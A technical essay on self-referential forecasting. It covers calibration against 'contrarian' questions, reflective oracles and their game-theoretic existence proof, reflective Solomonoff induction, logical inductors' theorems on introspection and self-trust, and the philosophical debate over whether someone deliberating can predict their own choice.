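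A method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005 is simple enough to run by hand. It computes a weighted total of past errors, where an error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast, and the weights depend on the next forecast. If the total at a forecast of 1 is zero or positive, the method forecasts 1. If not, and the total at a forecast of 0 is zero or negative, it forecasts 0. Otherwise, it chooses a forecast between 0 and 1 that makes the total zero.

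With only the equal-weight test, the method makes absurd forecasts on the contrarian question. It starts by forecasting 1, and the event doesn't happen. The total error is now −1, so it forecasts 0 the next day, and the event happens. The errors cancel, so it forecasts 1 again. Every forecast is as wrong as possible, but the average forecast equals the average outcome over every two days.

A second test can catch this by weighting each error by 2p − 1, where p is the forecast, so that it detects high forecasts that are too high and low forecasts that are too low. With both tests, the forecasts are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.375, and then about 0.53, 0.41, 0.54 and 0.42. They keep alternating around one half and slowly approach it.

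Perdomo turns such a method into a single forecaster by running it for n rounds, storing the rule used in each round, and then picking a stored rule at random for each new case. The errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With two continuous tests and a million rounds, his bound gives 99% confidence that neither error exceeds about 0.011. The method tells the forecaster what to do even if she knows nothing about the response function, which a proof of existence alone would not. But it requires a question that comes up many times and a response function that stays the same.

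A forecaster may also pass the tests while predicting poorly. Perdomo gives an example in which announcing p makes the true probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Every forecast is off by one percentage point, so there is no fixed point. An even mixture of 0.5 and a number slightly above it can come arbitrarily close to passing every continuous test. But its expected squared error is about 0.25, as bad as any forecast can do in this example, and it explains none of the variation in outcomes. Announcing 0 instead is slightly miscalibrated, because it makes the event 1% likely, but its expected squared error is only 0.01.

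The contrarian question with c = 0.5 is different, because there 0 and 1 are completely wrong and forecasts near one half have the smallest error available. Calibration is therefore no guide to whether a forecaster could have done better by moving the outcome. (Whether scoring rewards a forecaster for doing so is a separate dispute.)

### Reflective oracles

Programs that predict each other can face a contrarian question too. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if their choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both predict each other and choose the winning side, for the same reason that Wolpert's Bob and Alice couldn't both be right.

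*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this difficulty by using an oracle, which in computer science is a hypothetical source of answers that a program can consult while it runs. This oracle answers questions about programs that may also consult it.

A query consists of a program M and a threshold p, and asks whether M's chance of outputting 1 is greater than p. For now, assume that M always stops and outputs either 0 or 1. The oracle must answer yes if the chance is above p and no if it is below p. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer yes or no at random, with any odds. Each query gets a fresh random draw, even a repeated one. An oracle that meets these conditions for every query is called reflective.

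Now let M be a program that contradicts its oracle. It queries the oracle on whether M's chance of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle returns yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

If 1 − q were greater than 0.5, the oracle would always say yes, so M would never output 1. If 1 − q were less than 0.5, the oracle would always say no, so M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − q must equal 0.5, and the oracle must answer this query yes or no with equal probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is true of every reflective oracle. The same reasoning works for other thresholds. If M asks about 0.8, the oracle says yes 20% of the time and M outputs 1 with probability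 0.8.

An observer can use the oracle to estimate the probability that M outputs 1. She asks whether the probability is above 0.5, then asks about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Wyeth and colleagues show that this search gets as close to the true probability as she likes. The search never runs M, so it avoids the regress of a program simulating itself. If she asks about the exact true probability, the answer may be random, but the search still converges on that value from one side or the other. For the contrary program, she will find a probability of 0.5.

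She still won't know what M is about to do. The oracle tosses separate coins for M's query and hers, so the answer she receives gives her no information about M's output. M has no source of randomness except the oracle's answer, so the oracle creates the uncertainty that it then reports correctly. Any definite answer to M's query would have been false, and the oracle's probabilities are at least right, though a sceptic could fairly object that the oracle escapes refutation by not giving a definite answer.

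Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist. For a finite list of queries, they construct a game, assuming that programs make only queries on that list and query the oracle only a limited number of times. Each query has a player who chooses 0 or 1. The payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that the program outputs 1, and the payoff for choosing 0 is the threshold p. A player who maximises their payoff chooses 1 if the probability is above p, chooses 0 if it is below, and may randomise if the two are equal, which are the conditions the oracle must satisfy. Further players copy the main ones to supply independent answers when a program queries the oracle more than once.

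John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. An equilibrium of this game provides the oracle's odds. Three players are enough for the contrary program. Nash's theorem follows from Brouwer's, so the proof that the oracle exists uses the same kind of argument as Simon's pencil line.

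As with the bank run, some queries have several consistent answers. Suppose M is changed to output 1 if the oracle answers yes and 0 if it answers no. The oracle then satisfies its conditions if it always answers yes, always answers no or tosses a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove something similar for games: programs that use a reflective oracle to choose their best action will play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that leads to it. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose heads half the time. In games with several equilibria, the players coordinate because they all consult the same oracle, whose answers determine which equilibrium they play.

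A reflective oracle also has limits when programs run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never stops. Under the definition used by Wyeth and colleagues, the oracle may divide the remaining 0.5 between the two outputs in any proportion, so it may answer as if the chance of a 1 were any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.8.

This freedom is why a reflective oracle can't be relied on to solve the halting problem. To test whether a program P ever stops, one could write a second program that runs P and outputs 1 when P stops, then ask the oracle whether the output is 1. The oracle must return yes if P stops, but it may also return yes if P never stops, so that answer doesn't show whether P stops.

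The freedom is also necessary. Suppose a program repeatedly queries the oracle on whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, and outputs 1 as soon as the answer is no. If the oracle had any fixed chance above zero of answering no, the program would eventually output 1 with probability 100%, so the oracle should have answered yes every time. If the oracle does answer yes every time, the program never outputs anything, which is allowed because the conditions permit any answer about a program that never stops. An oracle that also had to be right about programs that never stop would have to answer no, but then the program would output 1 and the answer would be wrong.

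The original existence proof gave no way to build the general oracle. But at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, a result that Wyeth and colleagues take from a 2016 conference version of their paper. An ordinary program can therefore produce guesses that converge on the oracle's probability for each query. The program doesn't show how close its latest guess is, so a forecaster could run it until her publication deadline and still have no bound on her error.

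### Predictors inside the world they predict

Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to model players in a game that never ends. Each player has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses the action that then seems best. The players can learn to predict each other if each gives some probability to the strategies the others are actually using. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth.

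A list of possible strategies has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same list, because the other players are reasoning in the same way. This is hard to arrange, but some short lists meet the requirement. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or betray the other in every round. One list that works contains every strategy that cooperates until a set date and then betrays forever, but switches to permanent betrayal as soon as anyone betrays. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also on the list. For larger lists, earlier work had mostly produced impossibility proofs.

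The list of all strategies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle avoids those problems. Wyeth and colleagues show that it contains every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable set of beliefs about the list. Their players needn't know the game or each other's strategies. Each player uses Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. In any computable game, the probability that a given player is within any chosen margin of the best response then approaches 1. Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own policy.

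Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies the idea to pure prediction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of predicting the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones. It considers every program that might be generating the sequence and gives more weight to shorter ones. The ordinary version's forecasts are harder to compute than the hypotheses it considers, so a hypothesis that uses those forecasts may not be among them. Adding a deterministic oracle makes the forecasts computable, but it also enlarges the set of hypotheses, and the best predictor for the larger set is not computable with that oracle. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is among the hypotheses it considers, and so is every hypothesis that a program can compute from its forecasts.

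Kusum illustrates the gap with a result by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. In their sequence, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. An adversary who sees the ordinary predictor's forecasts can choose the odd bits so that its forecasts for the even bits repeatedly become quite uncertain, even though the rule always holds.

The reflective predictor learns the rule whatever the adversary does. Its list includes a hypothesis that copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits and gives probability 1 to the repetition for the even bits. Kusum measures performance by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the bit that occurred. The predictor's total log loss can exceed that of any hypothesis on the list by at most a constant, which grows with the length of the hypothesis's description. This hypothesis has the same loss as the predictor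 on the odd bits and no loss on the even bits, so the predictor's total loss on the even bits can never exceed the constant. The probability it gives to the correct even bit must therefore approach 1. If the description and the fixed overhead come to 100 bits, the predictor can give the correct even bit less than a 90% chance at most 657 times.

Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, whatever its source. As in Perdomo's work, the calibration tests treat nearby forecasts alike. The result holds even for a sequence built from contrarian questions, where an adversary makes the next bit 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. Every forecast below 0.49 would be followed by a 1, so if there were infinitely many of them, the predictor would fail a calibration test. The same is true of forecasts above 0.51, and of any other margin around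 one half, so the forecasts must converge on 50%. These forecasts are calibrated and, taken alone, express complete uncertainty about each bit, but anyone who knows the adversary's rule can name the next bit with certainty by checking whether the forecast is below one half.

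## How a forecaster can learn its own beliefs to limited precision

Probability theory restricts what a forecaster may believe about her later forecasts. Suppose the meteorologist thinks on Monday that there is a 25% chance of low pressure by Thursday. She will put the chance of rain on Saturday at 80% if the low pressure arrives and at 20% if it doesn't. Her forecast on Monday should then be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, which is 35%. If she said 50%, she would expect to lower her forecast by 15 points on average.

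The martingale property is that today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's. A forecaster can still foresee the likely direction of her own revision, so the common claim that nobody can is slightly too strong. The meteorologist thinks her forecast is three times as likely to fall as to rise, but it would fall by 15 points or rise by 45, so the expected change is zero.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of this kind in 1984 and called it Reflection. In a version that Monton (2002) discusses, if you are sure you will believe a claim to degree x tomorrow, you should believe it to degree x now. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* states the more general version, in which you should treat your future self as an expert and match your current degree of belief to your expected future one.

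One defence of the rule uses bets. Suppose the meteorologist is certain that she will say 20% on Thursday but says 35% today. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains for 35 cents today, then buy it back for 20 cents on Thursday. He makes 15 cents whether or not it rains. Briggs notes that such arguments support both Reflection and the standard rule for updating on evidence, so a counterexample to Reflection threatens the standard rule too.

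There are many apparent counterexamples. Suppose the meteorologist has to take a medicine on Wednesday that makes people certain it is going to rain. She knows she will say 100% on Thursday, but that gives her no reason to say it on Monday. According to van Fraassen (1995), his critics mostly used stories like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Forgetting causes a similar problem. If she has already seen the decisive reading but will have forgotten it by Thursday, she should trust Monday's forecast over Thursday's. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) keeps the original rule for learning and adds a backward-looking rule for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

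Reflection therefore seems right for changes that the forecaster regards as learning. But it assumes that she can form sensible expectations about her later beliefs, which is the hard part for a program forecasting its own output.

### Pricing what nobody has calculated yet

The meteorologist is mostly uncertain about the weather, while a program that knows its own code and data is uncertain about the result of a calculation that the code and data already determine. Classical probability theory doesn't allow this second kind of uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Such a reasoner would also have to be certain of its own outputs before calculating them.

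*Logical Induction* replaces perfect consistency with a weaker requirement about bets. Each day, its forecaster publishes prices for sentences in a formal language, including sentences about what particular programs output. A price of 0.6 means that anyone may buy or sell, for 60 cents, a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proven sentences, and the forecaster's task is to reach good prices long before the proofs arrive.

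The traders are programs too. Each day a trader outputs a strategy, a formula that turns the prices so far, including today's, into orders to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce its strategy on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. So an efficient trader may run longer on later days, but its running time can't grow exponentially.

A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to what it could lose and no limit to what it could gain. Its gains and losses are calculated by valuing its holdings under every assignment of true and false that simple logic hasn't yet ruled out, given the theorems proven so far. For example, a trader might buy ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If the prover then establishes that at least one of the sentences is true, but not which, the shares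 are worth at least $10. If the prices never moved, the trader could repeat the purchase forever without having to estimate whether either sentence is true.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. A trader may still make a lot of money from it, as long as the trader's gains are bounded.

Among other things, this condition means that every price must eventually settle. If the price of some sentence kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents per swing, without limit. Now suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. For each input n, the sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" takes little time to write but may take centuries to check. A trader who bought these sentences whenever they were cheap would always be paid in the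 end, so the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach $1, however long the check takes.

The inductor is itself a program whose outputs take time to check, so traders can bet on those outputs too. This could have made the definition impossible to satisfy, because prices and traders' orders depend on each other. *Logical Induction* avoids this problem by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so in effect traders can read prices only to finite precision.

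On day n, the algorithm merges the first n traders on a list of all efficient ones into a single large trader, with limits on how much each can lose. It considers a rule that raises the price of whatever this trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. As in Simon's election, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. There, the trader can't profit, because for each sentence it either places no order, buys at a full dollar or sells at zero. The algorithm looks for prices close enough to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true. Its total gains therefore stay below one dollar. The resulting prices are definite numbers that an ordinary computer can calculate, whereas a reflective oracle has to randomise.

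### What the inductor knows about today's prices

For example, let the nth sentence be "the nth digit of π is a 7". If no efficient method predicts these digits, the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.1. Now consider a second sequence whose nth sentence is "on day n, the price of the nth digit sentence is between 0.05 and 0.15". This sentence is true for all large n, and the introspection theorem implies that its price on day n approaches 1. If the range is 0.2 to 0.3 instead, the price approaches 0.

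The theorem does not guarantee this for the range from 0.1 to 0.2, because the digit price approaches one end of it. Suppose the range on day n runs from a to b, and take any efficiently computable margin δ that shrinks towards zero, such as 1/n. Then, for some error ε that also shrinks towards zero, the inductor gives the statement "my price is in this range" a probability above 1 − ε if the price is inside the range by more than δ, and below ε if it is outside by more than δ. The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is within δ of either end.

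An example shows roughly why this holds. Suppose the digit price is well inside the range, but the sentence saying so costs only 70 cents. A trader buys the sentence and makes 30 cents when the prover eventually recalculates the inductor's prices for that day and confirms it. If such bargains kept appearing, the trader would exploit the market. Near the end of a range, the trader can't enforce anything within a strip where it has to change gradually from buying to selling, because its strategy is continuous.

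All this concerns the output that the inductor is currently producing. The inductor computes its forecast and its self-forecast in the same search. Its algorithm goes through complete lists of prices, each containing a price for the digit sentence and a price for the statement about that price, and checks whether the whole list leaves the traders almost nothing to gain. Maxwell objected that a finished prediction can't be among the data used to compute it, but this search doesn't use the finished prediction as data.

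### The brain scanner at 80%

The brain-scanner claim, that you will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow, is a contrarian question with a threshold of 0.8. A logical inductor gets one such sentence each day, which is true exactly when the inductor's price for it that day is below 80 cents.

Prices far from 80 cents can't last. At 70 cents the sentence is true, so a buyer gains 30 cents. At 90 cents it is false, so a seller keeps the whole 90 cents. A trader who acts only when the price is more than a cent away from 80 gains at least 21 cents on every purchase and 81 cents on every sale. If this trader got infinitely many chances, it would exploit the market, so beyond some day the price must stay within a cent of 80. The same reasoning works for any fixed distance, however small. The general result, called the theorem on paradox resistance, is that for a contrarian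 question with any rational threshold p between 0 and 1, the inductor's price on the day in question converges to p.

At 79.99 cents the sentence is still true, and a buyer would make 20.01 cents. To profit reliably, a trader would have to buy at 79.99 and sell at 80.01, but a continuous strategy has to place smaller orders at prices in between. At some price in that range, the traders' combined orders nearly cancel, and the algorithm searches for such a price. A trader can switch from buying to selling more sharply as the days go by, but then the price lands even closer to 80.

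The trader could instead buy one share every day, whatever the exact price. Each share costs about 80 cents and pays a dollar on the days when the price falls below the threshold. If that happened on 90% of days, the trader would make about 10 cents a day. If it happened on 70% of days, a trader who sold every day would make about the same. Neither trader can make unlimited profits, so the price has to be below the threshold about 80% of the time. More exactly, the running frequency keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%, but the proof doesn't show that it settles there. A trader also can't find an efficient rule for picking days that reveals a lasting bias in the price.

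The price therefore approaches 80%, which is also roughly the chance that the price will turn out to be below 80%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes the person under the scanner similarly. Her credence ends up so close to 80% that she can't tell which side of it the scanner will report, and she thinks it about 80% likely that the scanner will report the claim as true. If she could tell which side, she would have a reason to change her credence.

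The inductor can still learn its own price to within a small margin. It becomes nearly certain that its price for the contrarian sentence is between 79 and 81 cents, and later that it is between 79.9 and 80.1. But it prices the statement "my price is below 80 cents" at about 80 cents, because that statement is equivalent to the contrarian sentence itself. The introspection theorem gives no guarantee for this statement, since the inductor's price is too close to the 80-cent cutoff.

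This ignorance is temporary. Once the day is over, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the old price precisely enough to see which side of the threshold it was on. The inductor's later prices for the old sentence go to 0 or 1 accordingly.

A price that nobody can exploit needn't be the most accurate one. A forecaster who always said 79.99% would make the sentence true every day, with a squared error of about 0.04. If the inductor's price is just below 80 cents on 80% of days and at or just above it on the rest, its average squared error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, four times as large. The steady forecast fails as a market price because a trader could buy every day and make about 20 cents each time. Perdomo's calibrated forecaster had the same weakness.

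When several prices are self-consistent, as in the newspaper's bank run, the ban on exploitation also does not determine which one results. If a sentence is true exactly when its price is *above* 50 cents, traders cannot exploit a price near 0 or a price near 1.

### Expecting tomorrow's price

Reflection is the requirement that a forecaster's present belief equal the belief she expects to have later. A theorem called "no expected net update" shows that a logical inductor comes to satisfy a version of this. The theorem covers any series of sentences that a program can write down efficiently, and any rule that assigns a later day f(n) to each day n and isn't too hard to compute. On day n, the inductor has a price for the nth sentence and an expectation of what that price will be on day f(n). The difference between the two shrinks to zero as n grows.

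Suppose, for example, that by day f(n) the inductor will have calculated the nth digit of π. On day n it can know that its price on day f(n) for "the nth digit is a 7" will be almost 0 or almost 1. It gives the price near 1 a probability of 10%, so it expects a later price of about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which is today's price. The inductor's revision can come entirely from calculation, whereas the meteorologist's will come from a pressure reading.

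"Expects" needs a definition, because the later price is a fixed number that the inductor hasn't yet computed. To estimate such a number on day 100, the inductor averages its prices for 100 sentences: "the number exceeds 0", "the number exceeds 0.01" and so on up to "the number exceeds 0.99". On day 1,000 it uses steps of 0.001, so its estimates of its own later prices become finer over time.

A forecaster can satisfy this condition and still have no faith in her later opinions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* gives the example of a reasoner who assigns a claim a probability of 50%. She is sure that she will later discover the truth and then assign the claim 0% if it is true and 100% if it is false. Her expected later probability is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as today's, so she meets the condition even though she knows that her later opinion will be wrong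 in either case.

### Trusting tomorrow's price

To rule out that reasoner, the inductor has to expect its later beliefs to follow the truth. Logicians long wanted proof systems to have a similar property: a system should be able to prove, for each statement, that if it can prove the statement, the statement is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents this, because any sufficiently strong system that proves this about a contradiction is inconsistent.

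With probabilities, a natural substitute is that the inductor should give a claim a probability of at least p if it learns that it will later give the claim a probability above p. For example, an inductor that finds a claim unlikely should become at least 95% sure of it on learning that it will later be more than 95% sure. The insane reasoner fails this test because, on learning that she will later be certain of a claim, she concludes that the claim is false.

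The contrarian sentence is a counterexample to this substitute as well. Let the sentence be "on day f(n), my price will be below 80 cents", and suppose the inductor learns today that its price on that day will be above 80 cents. The trust condition then requires a probability of at least 80%. But what the inductor has learned implies that the sentence is false, so the right probability is zero. The earlier forecaster can do better because it has been told which side of 80 cents the later price is on, while the later forecaster is uncertain about this, even though its reasoning is unimpaired and it has forgotten nothing.

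The self-trust theorem of *Logical Induction* repairs the condition by letting the inductor learn the later price only to limited precision. It uses a weight W instead of a sharp test of whether the later price is above p. W is 0 for prices up to p, then rises in a straight line to 1 at p + δ. Let T be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is that, in the limit, the inductor's expected value of T × W is at least p times its expected value of W. Loosely, among the cases where the later price is clearly above p, the inductor expects the sentence to be true at least a fraction p of the time.

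Suppose the inductor expects its later price for the contrarian sentence to be 79.99 cents with probability 80% and 80.01 cents with probability 20%. If p = 0.79 and δ = 0.005, both possible prices are above p + δ = 0.795, so W is 1 in either case. The sentence is true only in the first case, so the expected value of T × W is 0.8, which is more than 0.79. An inductor that knows only that its price will be above 79.5 cents is right to keep its probability at about 80%.

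With p = 0.8, the test is exactly at the threshold, so W is positive only when the later price is above 80 cents. The sentence is false in those cases, so T × W is always zero, and the theorem can hold only if the expected value of W also shrinks to zero. This must be true for every efficiently computable margin δ, including those that shrink quickly. The inductor must therefore expect any overshoot to be tiny compared with every margin it could efficiently use to look for one. This is a more exact way of saying that it can't tell which side of 80 cents the later price will be on.

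The contrarian sentence therefore satisfies one version of Reflection and violates another. Today's price of about 80 cents equals the expected later price, so the martingale property still holds. But deference to the exact later price fails, because that price carries information about the answer that the later forecaster couldn't use when setting it. Van Fraassen's critics relied on the Sirens or memory loss for their exceptions, but a sentence about a forecaster's own forecast creates an exception even when the forecaster is working normally.

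### Guarantees without a date

The strongest point in favour of this view is that Garrabrant and colleagues didn't assume any of the four results. They required only that the prices be computable and that no efficient trader exploit them, and accurate self-knowledge followed. They also didn't have to exclude sentences about the forecaster to avoid paradox. This is good evidence that a forecaster can have sensible beliefs about itself without predicting itself exactly.

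But the theorems describe what happens in the limit and don't restrict the prices on any particular day. If a logical inductor's prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited amount from those days. The inductor gets a guarantee only because it faces a similar question every day without end, so the theorems guarantee nothing for the person under the brain scanner, who is asked about one claim on one morning.

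No program can calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. If one could, we could test whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking its price after the calculated days. Finding a proof would show that the sentence is provable, and finding a price outside the margin after the corresponding day would show that it is not. One of these must happen eventually, because the price of an unprovable sentence always settles somewhere below 1. But no program can decide which sentences are provable in a theory rich enough to describe computation.

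This proof covers prices for arbitrary sentences, so it doesn't show that a forecaster must learn its own beliefs slowly. A narrower bound for introspection alone might still exist. The introspection theorem proves that some error ε shrinks to zero but not how fast, and *Logical Induction* leaves open the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence. Kusum's predictor has an explicit limit on its total error, but it needs a reflective oracle.

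The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. To set each day's prices, it tries possible lists of prices one by one until it finds one that works for all the traders, whose number grows every day. It can't focus on the question a user cares about, because it has no way of choosing what to compute next. Using weaker traders, such as ones limited to linear time, would make it faster, but the prices would reflect fewer patterns, including fewer in the inductor's own behaviour.

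Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They compare them with Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. Its basic idea of rewarding experts for accuracy and penalising them for complexity is nevertheless now common in statistics and machine learning, and they hope logical induction will lead to useful methods in the same way. The part most relevant to self-forecasting is probably the continuity condition, which they suspect is a general way for limited reasoners to avoid paradoxes of self-reference. It requires a forecaster to treat nearly equal values of its own output alike, which the forecaster could do without running a market. The theorems don't show how well such a forecaster would know its own beliefs after a finite number of questions.

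## Whether someone who is deciding can forecast the choice

Seth Lloyd had as much reason as his wife to expect that he would order the chile rellenos. Yet some philosophers hold that, while he was choosing, he should not have assigned a probability to ordering them. On their view, he could assign one to his wife's order, or to his own order next week.

Wolfgang Spohn defended the view that people can't predict their own choice while they are making it in 1977, and Isaac Levi summed it up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions. The milder one says that people can't be certain which option they will take while they are choosing. The stronger one says that they have no probability for any option, not even 50%. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts both with small corrections.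 For instance, a diner may be sure that he will order exactly one of the dishes on the menu. If the diner thinks himself 70% likely to order the chile rellenos, Levi calls the 70% "a useless epiphenomenon" as far as the decision is concerned, but doesn't claim that the diner is contradicting himself.

It is fairly easy to accept that predicting your own choice is useless for making it. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, imagines someone in bed who thinks she will probably stay there and takes this as a reason to get up. If the reason persuades her, she is no longer likely to stay in bed, and the reason disappears. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes one odd exception, Bob, who enjoys defying predictions, perhaps including his own. Bob's guess about what he will do matters to his choice, although any guess he defies will be wrong.

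Even if a belief about the choice is useless, the diner could still hold it. Spohn and Levi therefore use bets to argue that the diner should assign no probability at all to the choice.

### Bets on one's own act

Suppose a ticket pays $200 if it rains. On the betting account of probability, someone equally willing to buy or sell that ticket for $90 gives rain a probability of 45%. Only the ratio of price to prize matters, at least for moderate sums.

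Suppose a diner prefers chile rellenos to a burger, and the difference is worth $4 to him. A bookmaker offers a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if he orders the burger. He can buy it, order the burger and make $5, which more than makes up for the worse lunch. Another ticket costs $4 and pays $6 if he orders the burger. It would make him only $2, so he turns it down and has the rellenos. Both tickets cost two thirds of the prize, so someone betting on an event outside his control would normally want both or neither. The diner wants only the first because he can decide whether a ticket pays, and so he considers only whether the net gain exceeds $4. Rabinowicz uses these prices to explain Spohn's argument that a person has no betting odds for his own act, and therefore no probability for it.

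Levi considers tickets on the preferred dish instead. If a ticket that pays one dollar if the diner orders the rellenos costs 60 cents, he can buy it, order the rellenos and make 40 cents. At 99 cents he makes a cent, and at a dollar he loses nothing. If the highest price he would pay is his probability, he must be certain that he will order the rellenos. Levi thinks that nobody can regard something as an option while being certain of not doing it, so the burger is no longer an option. The same reasoning would remove every inferior option from every choice, leaving principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the diner has a probability for his order.

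Rabinowicz objects that buying the ticket and ordering the dish are separate acts. If the diner has any doubt that he will order the rellenos, he shouldn't pay a dollar for a ticket that pays at most a dollar. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may do best to change lanes and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if he isn't sure that he will change lanes. Levi answers that the diner chooses the ticket and the dish together, so he can't have this doubt. That is a fair answer, but the price then measures the diner's control over his lunch rather than what he expects to eat. Levi himself says that the betting rate in this situation "does not reveal a degree of belief".

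Rabinowicz concludes that probabilities and betting odds are less tightly connected than the argument assumes. Bets can distort other beliefs too. If a stranger offers you a bet on a horse, you may suspect that he knows something and change your opinion of the horse, but that doesn't mean you had no opinion before. To measure a belief about a later act, Rabinowicz imagines a bet that the agent forgets immediately, so that it can't affect what she does. A defender of Levi can reply that someone who bets and acts at the same moment has no time to forget. Even so, the argument seems to show only that ordinary bets can't measure a belief about one's present choice, not that there is no such belief.

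Leaving the probability blank is also difficult, because the diner's other opinions can determine it. Suppose he expects heartburn with probability 0.6 if he has the burger and 0.2 if he doesn't. He needs these figures to choose well. Suppose he also thinks the chance that he ate the burger is 0.75 if he has heartburn tonight and one third if he doesn't. Write a for the probability of the burger and b for the probability of heartburn. Then b = 0.6a + 0.2(1 − a) and a = 0.75b + (1 − b)/3. The only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, so these four opinions commit him to a probability for his own order. Rabinowicz, who gives the general equations, notes that a decision theory needs only the chances of consequences given acts. To have no probability for his order, the diner would have to do without some of his opinions about the chances of acts given consequences.

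### Beliefs that make themselves true

Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting account in 1926, also thought that people have no degree of belief about an act they are deciding on. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, compare his model to a bank of switches, each of which accepts or declines a gamble. The agent's settings show what she believes. But a gamble on how she will set one of the switches only adds a reward for setting it that way, so her response to it doesn't show what she expects to do. Liu and Price nevertheless think the model is trivial to extend. The agent could carry a digital assistant that estimates her choices from her purchases and restaurant bookings, and the two together would have a probability for her present choice.

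The philosopher James Joyce agrees that ordinary bets can't measure these probabilities, but he thinks an account of how people decide needs them. In his model, the diner might start equally confident of deciding on either dish. As the diner thinks about the last burger he had, the rellenos begin to seem better, and his confidence that he will decide on them rises to 80%. When it reaches 100%, he has decided.

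Joyce argues that the diner's growing confidence that he will decide on the rellenos is not wishful thinking, even though he has learned nothing new about his habits. The belief makes itself true, according to Joyce, because becoming confident of the decision is part of making it. Each rise in confidence therefore supplies evidence for itself. Joyce infers that a deliberating agent may ignore any earlier evidence about what she is likely to do.

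Liu and Price doubt that self-fulfilment alone can justify this. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed that way, but someone could still have had good evidence about the toss beforehand. They prefer an explanation from the philosopher Richard Moran. A person who wants to know whether she believes it is raining normally considers the weather, not her own mind. Similarly, she works out what she is going to do by considering what would be best, and while she is doing that, she isn't using evidence about her habits.

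Liu and Price conclude that Ramsey and Joyce disagree about little except the word "belief". Ramsey reserves it for states that respond to evidence, so on his account the diner first forms an intention and then believes he will act on it. Joyce counts the growing intention itself as a belief. Both accept that the intention can grow stronger and that earlier evidence about the diner doesn't control it. Liu and Price seem right, but their conclusion leaves open whether the diner can also keep the ordinary prediction his wife makes from his record.

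### Certain but undecided

Alan Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that people can forecast a choice while they are still making it. In one example, you give yourself a 50% chance of choosing red wine with dinner, and you know you will be deliberating about it at seven. If you can't assign a probability to a choice while deliberating about it, you will lose your 50% at seven and gain a new probability once you have chosen. The usual rule for updating on evidence produces neither change. The view also conflicts with Reflection, because you can't match your present probability to a later one that won't exist. Your guests could also have a probability for your choice while you have none, although you know more about your own thoughts than they do.

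Liu and Price reply in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) that such gaps are common wherever updating takes time. An airport's mechanical arrivals board, for example, shows no time while its flaps are turning. They also imagine that Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over in the garden. A constable who told his inspector that she is 75% sure would be misleading him.

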